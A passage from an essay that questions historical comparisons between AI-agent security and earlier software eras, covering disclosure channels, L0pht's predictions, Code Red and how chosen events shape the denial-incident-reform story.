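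CVEs and bug bounties, which desktop vendors lacked for years, are already available to vendors of AI agents, but not all of them use them. Piao and colleagues compare the 64% of AI vendors that have some channel for reports with an earlier finding that 72% of the 100 largest US companies had a bug bounty. They suggest the rate is lower because many AI vendors are young companies that put growth first. The comparison understates the gap, since a contact address is enough to count as a channel. CVEs and bounties also suit flaws that a vendor can isolate, so they may lead vendors to focus on the parts of an agent where flaws can be isolated.

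### Waves chosen with hindsight

People choosing earlier software to compare with agents tend to remember the vendors who were wrong. L0pht's slogan survives because the group produced working attacks, while flaws that a vendor called theoretical and that stayed theoretical tend to be forgotten. Amazon's answer of 2009 may concern such a flaw, since no large public breach is known to have come from spying on a neighbouring cloud customer. Of about 76,000 software flaws published between 2009 and 2018, researchers found evidence of real attacks on only about 5.5%. A vendor that dismissed all of them as unlikely to be exploited would have been right about 94% of the time, but its mistakes would have included the disastrous cases that people still talk about.

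The dates also depend on which events a historian picks. A history of desktop software that starts with the Morris worm puts the incident before the vendors' denials, while one that starts with L0phtCrack and ends with Code Red puts the denials first. For web applications, choosing a large card theft of 2005 instead of Heartland would shorten the delay by four years. With enough events to choose from, a historian could make almost any technology appear to follow the sequence of denial, incident and reform.

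The four waves are also not independent, because each later wave began with the lessons of the one before. Microsoft appears in three of them, and many of the same researchers moved from one to the next. Device makers had CVEs from the start because desktop vendors had needed them. Four cases, especially related ones, are too few to support a general historical rule.

Predictions are better evidence than accounts given afterwards, and at least one survives. Around the turn of 2000, a reader of the website Slashdot asked L0pht about a forecast that the public would not learn the basic lessons of security until a second great internet worm. L0pht called the forecast "right on track" but did not believe that Microsoft and its customers needed a worm to teach them, according to Linux Today's *Slashdot* interview. The forecast held up well, as Code Red arrived about 18 months later and Gates's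 memo followed six months after that. But L0pht had told the Senate in 1998 that any of its seven members could take down the internet in 30 minutes, and nobody has ever done so.

Researchers could run a similar test for agents by listing the reports that vendors rejected in 2026, such as those behind the seven refusals that Spira, Cohen and colleagues received. In 2028, they could check how many of the reported attacks criminals have used and how many of the vendors have changed their answer. The list would have to include the dull reports as well as the alarming ones.
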